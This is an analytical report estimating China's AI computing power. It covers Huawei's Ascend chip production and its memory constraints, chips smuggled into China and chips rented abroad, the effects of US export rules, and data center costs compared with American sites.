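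The 950DT uses the scarce HBM and has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. Huawei lists versions with 144 GB and 96 GB of memory. Epoch assumes that the 2026 chips are the 96 GB version, because CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing eight-layer HBM stacks than twelve-layer ones.

The table shows Epoch's estimate of where the memory for the 2026 chips comes from. The last column multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each, which is 0.76 H100e for a 910C and about 0.51 for either type of 950. The total is slightly below Epoch's figure of 880,000.

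| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 867,000 |

About a third of the chips, with 42% of the compute, depend on foreign memory. Each 910C also uses two logic dies, and many of the 910Cs probably contain foreign ones. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls, and expected them to run out by mid-2026. Without any foreign memory, Huawei's output in 2026 would be about 500,000 H100e, or 2% of Nvidia's. Counting only the chips with Chinese HBM, it would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's.

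Even with the foreign parts, Huawei's total compute rose by only about 60% from 2025 to 2026, although its production almost doubled from about 800,000 chips. Compute grew more slowly because half of the 2026 chips are the 950PR, which is slower than the 910C that made up most of the 2025 chips.

### More chips or faster chips?

Huawei's 2026 output trails Nvidia's in both number and speed:

Number: 5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million ≈ 3.9

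Speed: 3.9 H100e per Nvidia chip ÷ 0.59 H100e per Ascend chip ≈ 6.6

Total: 3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

If Huawei made as many chips as Nvidia but its chips stayed at their current speed, it would produce about 3.5 million H100e, or 15% of Nvidia's total. If it still made 1.5 million chips but they were as fast as Nvidia's, it would produce about 5.8 million H100e, or 25%. Chip speed therefore explains more of the gap than chip volume, but the two are hard to separate in practice because Huawei chose smaller, slower dies so it could make more of them.

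Huawei said at its annual conference in September that its next chip, the 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). The 960DT should do twice as much arithmetic as the 950, which would make it about equal at 8 bits to Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping more than four years earlier. Huawei plans to double performance again with the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

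Before this announcement, Epoch had expected Nvidia's lead in 4-bit speed per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027, as Rubin chips arrived. Rubin's lead over the 960DT would be about 9 times. A second version, the 960PR, is due in the third quarter of 2027 and would cut that lead to about 4.4 times. But part of that improvement comes from optimizing the chip for short number formats, and would not carry over to work that needs longer ones. Even with the faster schedule, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei around four years behind through 2030.

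A faster chip also doesn't help much if the supply of HBM limits production. The 960DT can have up to 288 GB of HBM, twice as much as the larger 950DT, and does twice the arithmetic. With the same supply of HBM, Huawei could make only half as many 960DTs as 950DTs, so the total compute would be the same. To get more compute from that supply, Huawei would have to sell the 960DT with less than 288 GB.

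SMIC's next process will not solve the speed problem either. It should be only about 20% denser than the current one, so most of the planned improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Packages with more parts are more likely to fail during assembly, and each failure wastes more good silicon and memory.

### Linking thousands of chips

Huawei compensates for slower individual chips mainly by connecting more of them. Nvidia links 72 GB200 chips in a rack so that they work almost like one large processor, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does the same with 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks. Huawei's system has about 290 H100e of computing power, compared with about 180 for Nvidia's, but it uses over five times as many chips and needs more space, cables and power. Epoch considers Huawei most competitive in such large systems. Huawei says it has installed more than 1,000 systems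 based on the 910C.

Huawei planned to go much further with its "SuperPoDs", which were to connect 8,192 Ascend 950s in 2026 and 15,488 Ascend 960s in 2027. Connecting that many chips requires a different kind of network. In Nvidia's rack and in the CloudMatrix, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even if all of them do so at once. Huawei can't build such a network for thousands of chips, so it arranged the connections in levels:

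64 chips in a rack × 16 racks = 1,024 chips

1,024 chips × 8 groups = 8,192 chips

Neighboring chips have fast, direct links, but data for a distant chip has to pass through several shared connections, any of which may be congested. Huawei gives a speed equivalent to about 1 terabyte per second in each direction for each chip, slightly faster than Nvidia's current-generation link. But this is the speed at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may arrive at a distant chip more slowly. Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show whether it does, such as how much data can pass between two halves of the system at once.

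The SuperPoD design particularly suits "mixture of experts" models, because it can spread their specialized parts over many chips. Many recent models are of this type, and they use only a few of their parts for each word fragment. According to Huawei, 96% of the messages in this kind of work are only two bytes long, so the number of messages a chip can handle matters more than the bandwidth of its connection. A weakness of Nvidia's approach is that its network is nine times slower between racks than within one.

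The systems Huawei has launched are smaller than planned. The current SuperPoD has at most 1,024 chips and the next one 4,096, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026). The original design needed another layer of switches at exactly the smaller size, which could explain the reduction. Experts quoted in *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026), from the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, instead blame limited production and the HBM shortage. Both explanations are plausible, and Nvidia also had trouble manufacturing its much smaller racks.

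Several SuperPoDs can still form a larger cluster over a slower network. Huawei says it can connect 512,000 Ascend 960s this way. That cluster would have about 517,000 H100e, a third of what Colossus 2 has now. It would require four months of Huawei's chip production at the 2026 rate.

### Software and the failed DeepSeek run

Chips reach only part of their theoretical speed, and software heavily affects how much. In one SemiAnalysis test of identical Nvidia racks, switching to a different program for running models raised output almost fivefold. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, is more than ten years younger, and in 2025 developers described it as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. DeepSeek's tests suggested that Huawei's 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with the 76% its specifications imply.

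Almost all Chinese companies avoided the problem by training on foreign chips. Over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. In January 2024, iFlytek became the first company to report training a large language model entirely on Chinese chips.

DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model shows how hard it could be to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a single training run on Ascend, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis also reported that the attempt had delayed DeepSeek's next model.

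Huawei has since tried to make its chips easier to program. The Ascend 950 supports the way of organizing calculations that CUDA is based on, even though this takes up space on an already small die. Huawei has also released much of CANN as open source. It says more than 5,000 developers now use CANN each month, 61% of them from outside the company. Huawei also says that models running on clusters of 100,000 chips now use 35% of the chips' theoretical speed, up from 20%. If this is correct, it matters more for training, because the same chips would do 75% more useful work.

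Epoch thinks Huawei's CANN software could improve quickly because Chinese developers have few alternatives. Their work will expose faults that Huawei can fix, much as Nvidia has benefited from demanding American customers. Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia chips for training when they can get them.

### Large models trained on Chinese chips

Some Chinese companies have now succeeded where DeepSeek failed. The model that Meituan says it trained on 50,000 Chinese accelerators is LongCat 2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). As Tech Buzz China explains, LongCat is a mixture of experts and uses only about 48 billion parameters for each token. Meituan trained it on some 35 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter and token, which gives:

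6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. They therefore can't be 910Cs and are probably the older 910B, which has 64 GB, or something similar. Fifty thousand 910Bs have about as much computing power as 19,000 H100s. If they ran at 30% of their theoretical speed and lost some time to failures, the training run would take about 33 days.

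Meituan says it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model during training. A run of this size is therefore possible on Chinese chips, and a failure like R2's is not inevitable. But Meituan designed the model around the chips' weaknesses, for example by storing common patterns in memory so that the chips had less to calculate. It has not published how long the run took or what share of the chips' maximum speed it achieved. LongCat also performs well below the leading models.

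The evidence on DeepSeek's V4, released as a preview in April 2026, is less clear. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of its training, but nothing shows that it used them for the first and most expensive stage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips and that four of them were equivalent to one recent Nvidia chip.

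Tech Buzz China found that one Nvidia GB300 does as much work as three to five Ascend chips when running models, and as much as eight to ten when training a leading model. The gap is wider for training because it requires more arithmetic and the chips have to exchange results constantly. By the same analysis, DeepSeek's 16,000 chips could probably serve all its current users. Huang's claim that China already has enough computing power is therefore much stronger for running models than for training them.

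Tech Buzz China also considered a larger training run, similar in scale to that of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which it estimates took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 depending on how well it ran. The same number of GB300s could in theory finish in about five days. The final run may be only a fifth of the computing work on a new model, so a developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. Huawei's total 2026 production of the 950DT is about 320,000, so one or two Chinese companies could get enough chips if others went without.

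Chips from other companies would add little to a single training run on Huawei's Ascends. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025, but they use different software and connections from Huawei's. They are more useful for separate jobs such as experiments and inference, which can free the Ascends for training.

### Building upward

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack logic dies on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of 5-nanometer-class circuits hold about twice as many transistors as one layer of the same area, so Huawei would no longer depend entirely on how finely SMIC can print circuits. Stacking also saves time and power because signals can travel a short distance between layers instead of a long one across the die.

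The first product to use it is a phone chip, due in 2026. According to Huawei, stacking made this chip 54% denser, cut its power use by 41% and let it run up to 13% faster. The power saving and the speed gain come from different settings, so a phone can't have both at once. Huawei plans to practice on phone chips for several years before using the method in an Ascend chip in 2030.

A large AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone chip. Both dies have to work, so their yields multiply. At the 70% yield in Epoch's example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work (0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49). With 800-square-millimeter dies and a 12% yield, only about 1% would work, even before any losses from bonding. Heat is also a problem because a phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts and an AI chip uses hundreds.

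China has experienced chip-packaging companies, and it can still import most of the machines that bond dies together. Chinese customers' share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, two years before Huawei, using a 1.6-nanometer-class process. That would give Nvidia almost four times as many transistors over the same area as Huawei's Ascend chips of that year.

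### Output in 2028 and 2030

Epoch's main projection assumes that Huawei gets all its HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC. CXMT's use of wafers for HBM rises to 100,000 a month by the end of 2028, and Huawei's share of the result falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it. On these assumptions, Huawei would produce just under one million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. This is hardly more than in 2026, because the 2026 total includes foreign memory and the 950PR. The causes of the gap would change considerably, however:

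| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | Almost 200 times | About 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The third row is the product of the first two. As Chinese memory production grows, the lower speed of Huawei's chips becomes almost as important as the shortage of memory. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed because Nvidia has improved bandwidth more slowly. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. This is probably the better comparison for decode, which depends on bandwidth.

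The projection could be too low because it leaves out chips without HBM, which provide over 40% of Huawei's compute in 2026. Epoch saw no sign in Huawei's plans that it would keep using other types of memory, but the company could change its plans, for example by making a fast 960PR with cheaper memory. Smuggled HBM could also raise output. Epoch calculated that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese factories in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would produce about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch considers that much smuggling implausible.

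The projection could also be too high, because it assumes SMIC and the packaging companies can keep up with the memory supply. Even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges, Nvidia would still produce more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

For 2030, Epoch made a rougher and deliberately optimistic estimate. It assumed that China could process two million memory wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million that some analysts expect, and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Epoch also assumed that the Ascend 980 would do eight times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the 950. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, fewer than Nvidia will make in 2026.

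### Huawei's claims and other forecasts

SemiAnalysis was more pessimistic than Epoch about 2026, writing in September 2025 that Huawei could not make even one million chips without more foreign HBM. It estimated that Chinese HBM could support at most 300,000 chips, close to Epoch's figure of 240,000. Their forecasts of total production differ mainly because Epoch counts the 950PR. SemiAnalysis had considered slower types of memory but thought them unsuitable for leading models. Epoch's total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026.

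More optimistic assessments of China's chip industry measure market share or what the chips can do, rather than how much total computing power China produces. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast by analysts who expect Huawei and Cambricon to benefit most as Chinese customers move away from Nvidia and AMD. Chinese companies could reach that share and still produce only a few percent as much compute as Nvidia if few foreign chips enter the country. Tech Buzz China's conclusion that China is "approaching practical self-sufficiency" refers to what Chinese chips can do, and it adds that the loss of efficiency is substantial.

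Huawei also plans to present its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) design at an engineering conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). A better design could make each stack faster, but a Chinese factory would still have to mass-produce it.

Huawei's account of its own supply supports the lower estimates. At the September conference, rotating chairman Eric Xu said that production was too tight to meet demand even within China. The company has put off selling its AI chips abroad for the same reason (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Huawei may still use its protected home market to win customers in other countries, as Huang warned, but it would first need chips to spare.

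## How much American computing power does China still get?

Chinese factories supply less than half of the computing power that Chinese AI companies use. Almost all the rest comes from American-designed chips. Nvidia sells some legally, smugglers bring others into China, and data centers abroad rent Chinese companies the use of chips that never enter the country.

Legal sales of American AI chips to China have shrunk. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the United States began requiring a license to export it. Because Nvidia had slowed the chip down, these imports added only as much computing power as about 220,000 H100s. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped shipping the much faster H200 to China, although it has some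 American licenses to do so.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about as much as xAI had at the time. The 90% interval, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

The estimate combines two separate attempts to measure the same trade. For the first, analysts listed the cases of diverted or missing chips in indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. They reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. Then they raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about 25% of the trade had come to light, with a range of 10 to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. As a rough illustration, suppose that 150,000 H100e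 of the alleged chips really arrived. The total would then depend on the detection rate:

At 80%: 150,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 190,000 H100e

At 25%: 150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000 H100e

At 10%: 150,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1,500,000 H100e

The full simulation gave a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so this one assumption accounts for most of the uncertainty.

The second estimate started from the market inside China, where reselling restricted chips is legal. Reporters found 70 to 100 sellers there in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then added about a fifth for chips that buyers obtained without a reseller. The median result was 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

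The two results are fairly close, but they are not fully independent because some of the same cases contributed to both. The combined figure of 660,000 is closer to the higher estimate, even though the lower one had more weight, because both distributions have a long upper tail and averaging such distributions raises the median.

An earlier estimate by ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000 H100e. The two estimates differ less in the number of chips (378,000 against 466,000) than in the chips' speed, because Epoch AI thinks smugglers carried more of Nvidia's newest chips in 2025.

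China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and its own production by the end of 2025. The smuggled share of the compute in the country was therefore:

660,000 ÷ (1,200,000 + 660,000) ≈ 35%

The share would be 19% at the low end of the interval and 57% at the high end, so smuggling could be a secondary source of chips or the largest one.

### The main cases

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in the list of allegations. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through another company. Prosecutors say that most of the servers went to China, but the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that arrived there, all in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the diverted servers reached China.

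The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's data centers found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would provide about as much computing power as 111,000 H100e. No court has established where they are, and the estimate allows for none having gone to China. Bloomberg and The New York Times put Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. The nonprofit C4ADS (2026) found that the company has a network of owners that may have ties to China. A data center business owned by Bain Capital has since removed Megaspeed as a tenant (Tom's Hardware, *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*).

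C4ADS also searched public records for individual transactions. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. Chinese universities and research institutes bought another 56 chips in about six months, and most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. These transactions are tiny compared with the large cases, and C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the volume, but they are good evidence that restricted chips reach sensitive users.

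Nvidia's board has set up a committee to oversee national security risks and compliance with export controls. Huang now accepts that smuggling happens, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about its scale.

### What the trade records add

Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on catching anyone. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, as Epoch AI reported in September 2026. The servers in the Supermicro case give a rough price for converting the difference into computing power:

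$2.5 billion ÷ 141,000 H100e ≈ $17,700 per H100e

$3.2 billion ÷ $17,700 ≈ 180,000 H100e

That would be a little over a quarter of the central smuggling estimate from one country alone. But trade statistics rarely match exactly, and the customs category for servers includes ordinary machines that are legal to sell to China. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling on this scale but doesn't prove it.

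Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a higher estimate in *No Red Flags*, an article for SemiAnalysis. They write that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, and that public trade statistics for 2026 alone point to at least $11 billion worth. They acknowledge that some mismatches in the trade records have an innocent explanation, since China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it shipped them. Their main evidence that the trade includes AI servers is that machines arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers.

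At the Supermicro price, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100e, so smugglers could have brought in nearly as much in 2026 as in all previous years combined. Some of the $11 billion may be ordinary servers, which would lower the figure. The 1.5 GW is harder to convert because newer chips provide more computing power per megawatt. At a large Malaysian site that uses both, older Nvidia chips provide about 680 H100e per megawatt and newer ones about 1,300. At those rates, 1.5 GW would be between 1 and 2 million H100e. This is well above 660,000, but it also covers most of an additional year.

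### Rented chips

Until November 2026, renting was the simplest way for a Chinese company to use Nvidia's best chips, and it was legal. Since February 2025, ByteDance has leased servers with H100s in Malaysia from a company called Aolani, and it later gained access to a cluster of newer Blackwell chips there. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, an Nvidia spokesman defended such arrangements, saying that the rules "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries".

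In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). These chips provide about 37,500 H100e of computing power, roughly 50 times the amount that now requires a license. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia signed contracts for five to seven years. At least eleven entities linked to the Chinese state also tried to get restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

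Nobody publishes a total for how much American computing power China rents. To set an upper limit, King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, started with all the AI chips sold between 2022 and 2025, about 20 million H100e. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left 16 million, subtracting what the leading American AI laboratories use left 11 million, and further deductions left 9 million. This is everything that customers anywhere could have rented, so China's share must be much smaller. For a lower limit, King added up the rentals that journalists and companies had reported, which came to 670,000 H100e. She thinks the true figure is probably near this lower limit. Analysts at ChinaTalk estimated about 1 million.

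The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, also puts rented compute at 1 million H100e, but at the end of 2026. It projected that this would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027 if the rules stayed the same. Most of the concern about renting was therefore about future growth.

### How the estimates fit together

Smuggled chips add to the compute in China, while rented chips add only to what Chinese companies can use. The table combines the estimates for around the end of 2025.

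| Source of compute | Location of the chips | Estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese production | China | 1,200,000 |
| Smuggling | China | 660,000 |
| Renting | Abroad | 670,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Total | | About 2,500,000 to 2,900,000 |

The total agrees with the 2.5 million H100e that ChinaTalk got by counting chip supply. Another ChinaTalk analyst, who had not seen that result, got 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China would need to train and run its models. He called his method less precise and warned that both methods could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

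In the table, renting provides 26 to 35% of the total. Kok and colleagues report that Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, separately estimated about 30%. American-designed chips provide at least 60%, counting smuggled chips, rented chips and H20s. The true share is probably higher, because Chinese companies also bought A800s and H800s while these were legal.

Some chips may be counted twice. For example, if Megaspeed's missing chips are still in Southeast Asia and serve Chinese customers remotely, they should be counted as rented. That reclassification would change the estimate of compute in China but not the total.

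ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) gives the Institute for Progress's estimate that Chinese companies will have access to a total of 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026. Most of the increase from 2025 has a known source, though the estimate seems high next to that year's totals. With 1 million rented abroad, 3.6 million would be in China, against about 1.9 million a year earlier. Chinese production in 2026 adds about 1.1 million, which leaves some 600,000 for legal and smuggled imports. This is close to what the SemiAnalysis trade figure implies. The match is partly luck, since each of these numbers could easily be off by half, and many of the chips made late in the year won't be running yet.

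Without smuggling and renting, Chinese companies would have had less than half as much compute at the end of 2025, so the American restrictions have been much less effective in practice than on paper. Even so, counting rented chips as Chinese would lower the American lead in total compute only from about seven times to between five and six times. This supports McGuire's view that Chinese companies are short of chips.

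### Why there is still no large Chinese site

The smuggled chips went to many buyers. Combined in one supercomputer, they would provide 660,000 H100e, more than five times the compute of Ulanqab and slightly less than that of the fifth-largest site in the world. But one seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. The largest deal by a named broker in Epoch AI's list was for 4,800 chips, about 4% of Ulanqab's compute. Large orders also attract attention, and Nvidia insisted on inspecting the installation for one worth $120 million. Even the plan Tom's Hardware described for 115,000 restricted chips in western China involved 39 data centers.

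Smuggled chips also come in several generations, from the A100, released in 2020, to the B200. A company can use such a mixture for separate jobs, but it is awkward for one large training run because the fastest chips have to wait for the slowest.

The final buyers in the Supermicro case are not publicly known, so one of them could have a larger cluster. But even if half of all the smuggled compute had gone to one site, that site would have about 330,000 H100e, less than half the compute of the world's fifth-largest site.

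Rented chips are in other countries, so they don't produce a large site in China. DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia grew from 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 584,000 in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*. It now has twice as much compute as the Chinese sites at Ulanqab, Horinger, Wuhu and Zhangbei combined. Epoch doesn't know who owns the chips there, and the customers could be from any country.

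Washington also keeps more control over chips outside China. American officials can do little about a chip once it is in a Chinese data center, but a data center in Malaysia that breaks American rules may lose access to the new chips, spare parts and bank loans it needs.

### The first weeks of the November rule

The new license requirements affected deliveries within days. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). Dell and Supermicro told customers in those countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. The halt goes further than the rule, which requires a license for the sales but does not ban them. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, according to Inquisitr's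 *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026).

Bankers also reacted, pausing work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would have served ByteDance, according to Kok and colleagues. Nanos and colleagues write that some data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

Tencent's executives said the effect would depend on the type of work. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, saw no impact on the company's cloud business because it mainly runs inference, for which a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips was enough. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that training the next version of its Hunyuan model would now take longer. He added, "It sets everyone back in China" (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*).

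Alibaba gave a more mixed account. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's own chips could already support the training of very large models. But he expects production to increase substantially only in 2027 or 2028, so even if the chips are good enough, there won't be many of them next year. Wu also said that Alibaba's targets for 2030 had not changed, but that growth in cloud revenue, 53% in the latest quarter, could slow to between 30% and 45% before recovering by 2028. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centers around the world, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026).

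Spending plans, which are better evidence than statements to investors, are changing in the same direction. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 but is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. None of the three has decided on final amounts, because they don't yet know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

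The money will buy less computing power than before, because Huawei's chips do much less arithmetic per dollar than Nvidia's. Supply is also tight. SMIC's factories are running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers have to wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, according to an analyst Kok and colleagues interviewed. The stricter foundry rule makes the shortage worse, because TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers.

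Start-ups are more exposed than large companies because they own fewer chips and may have to rent from their competitors. Moonshot warned that losing access to overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. AsiaOne reports that Z.AI has already fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. The rule can't be the only cause of that delay, because the grace period for existing rentals has not ended and Chinese companies were struggling to find overseas capacity before the rule.

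The Institute for Progress projected that Chinese companies' total access would grow from 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later, including the 2.8 million from renting. If all the renting stopped and nothing replaced it, the total would be 6 million, an increase of 30% instead of 91%. The real effect should be smaller, because the rule exempts small rentals and recommender systems, and BIS can license other rentals. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

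## Do money, electricity or Beijing's choices hold China back?

China has plenty of electricity, and its largest technology companies could afford a much bigger site than any they have. Beijing's choices have recently become a larger obstacle than money or electricity. In early November 2026, the government was reportedly keeping out about 600,000 Nvidia H200s, a chip that Washington had agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy. Together, those chips would have almost five times the compute of the largest known Chinese site.

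### Spending and revenue

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese companies do. In McGuire's comparison of cloud companies, the American ones spend about seven times as much on data centers. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. By comparison, Huawei's whole Horinger site cost an estimated $6.4 billion.

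The difference in revenue is even larger. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, including indirect income from cloud services and advertising. For start-ups the figure is closer to 1%. The investment firm Evli cites annualized revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic in July and $40 billion for OpenAI in August, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI had revenue on the order of a billion dollars.

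Chinese models have many users but earn little at home. Their share of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, rose from about 20% to 48% in the year to June 2026. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese customers pay for video generation but hardly at all for text and general assistants, so Chinese AI companies increasingly depend on customers abroad. Fortune (2026) reports that capital is also tighter in China, which pushes companies toward open models and low costs.

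The largest companies can pay for AI out of their other businesses, and they have tried to. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are slow enough to export, at list prices totaling over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Colossus 2, including its buildings, had cost about that much by June 2026. If each card stays below the main export threshold of 4,800 TPP, three million would provide at most about 900,000 H100e. The three companies were therefore willing to pay at least $38,000 per H100e for cards that are probably poor at training large models, since graphics cards usually lack fast links to one another.

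Prices on the unofficial market also suggest that Chinese companies are shorter of chips than of money. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. The H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip, so its price would normally have fallen. Sellers could hardly have tripled the price if Chinese companies were spending little because they lacked money or customers.

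Low Chinese spending therefore seems to result largely from the chip shortage, as McGuire argued. After the November rule on rented chips, for example, Alibaba's chief executive said the company could scale back its long-term data center plans, according to Kok and colleagues.

Money would matter more if the chips were available. Colossus 2 had cost about $36 billion by June, while 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue is only about $10 billion a year. A start-up like Moonshot could not pay for such a site from its sales, so one of the internet giants, a state company or someone with very patient investors would have to own it.

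### The cost of a unit of compute

Chinese builders also get less for their money. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, and the figures for Colossus 2 are from June because those include a cost. Envision Galaxy, which started operating in November, is at Ulanqab but separate from the larger VNET campus there.

| Site | Country | Compute (H100e) | Estimated cost | Cost per H100e | IT power per H100e |
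|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | US | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion | $31,000 | 0.8 kW |
| Colossus 2 (June) | US | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion | $32,000 | 0.9 kW |
| New Carlisle | US | 818,000 | $39.3 billion | $48,000 | 1.3 kW |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 81,000 | $6.4 billion | $79,000 | 2.1 kW |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | China | 48,000 | $4.5 billion | $94,000 | 2.5 kW |

By these figures, a unit of compute costs about two and a half times as much at Horinger as at Colossus 2. The comparison can be used to split the gap between the two sites into two parts:

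Spending: $35.8 billion ÷ $6.4 billion ≈ 5.6

Compute per dollar: $79,000 ÷ $32,200 ≈ 2.5

Total: 5.6 × 2.5 ≈ 14

If Huawei had spent the same $6.4 billion at Colossus 2's unit cost, Horinger would have about 199,000 H100e. It would then be the largest known site in China but still far behind the leaders.

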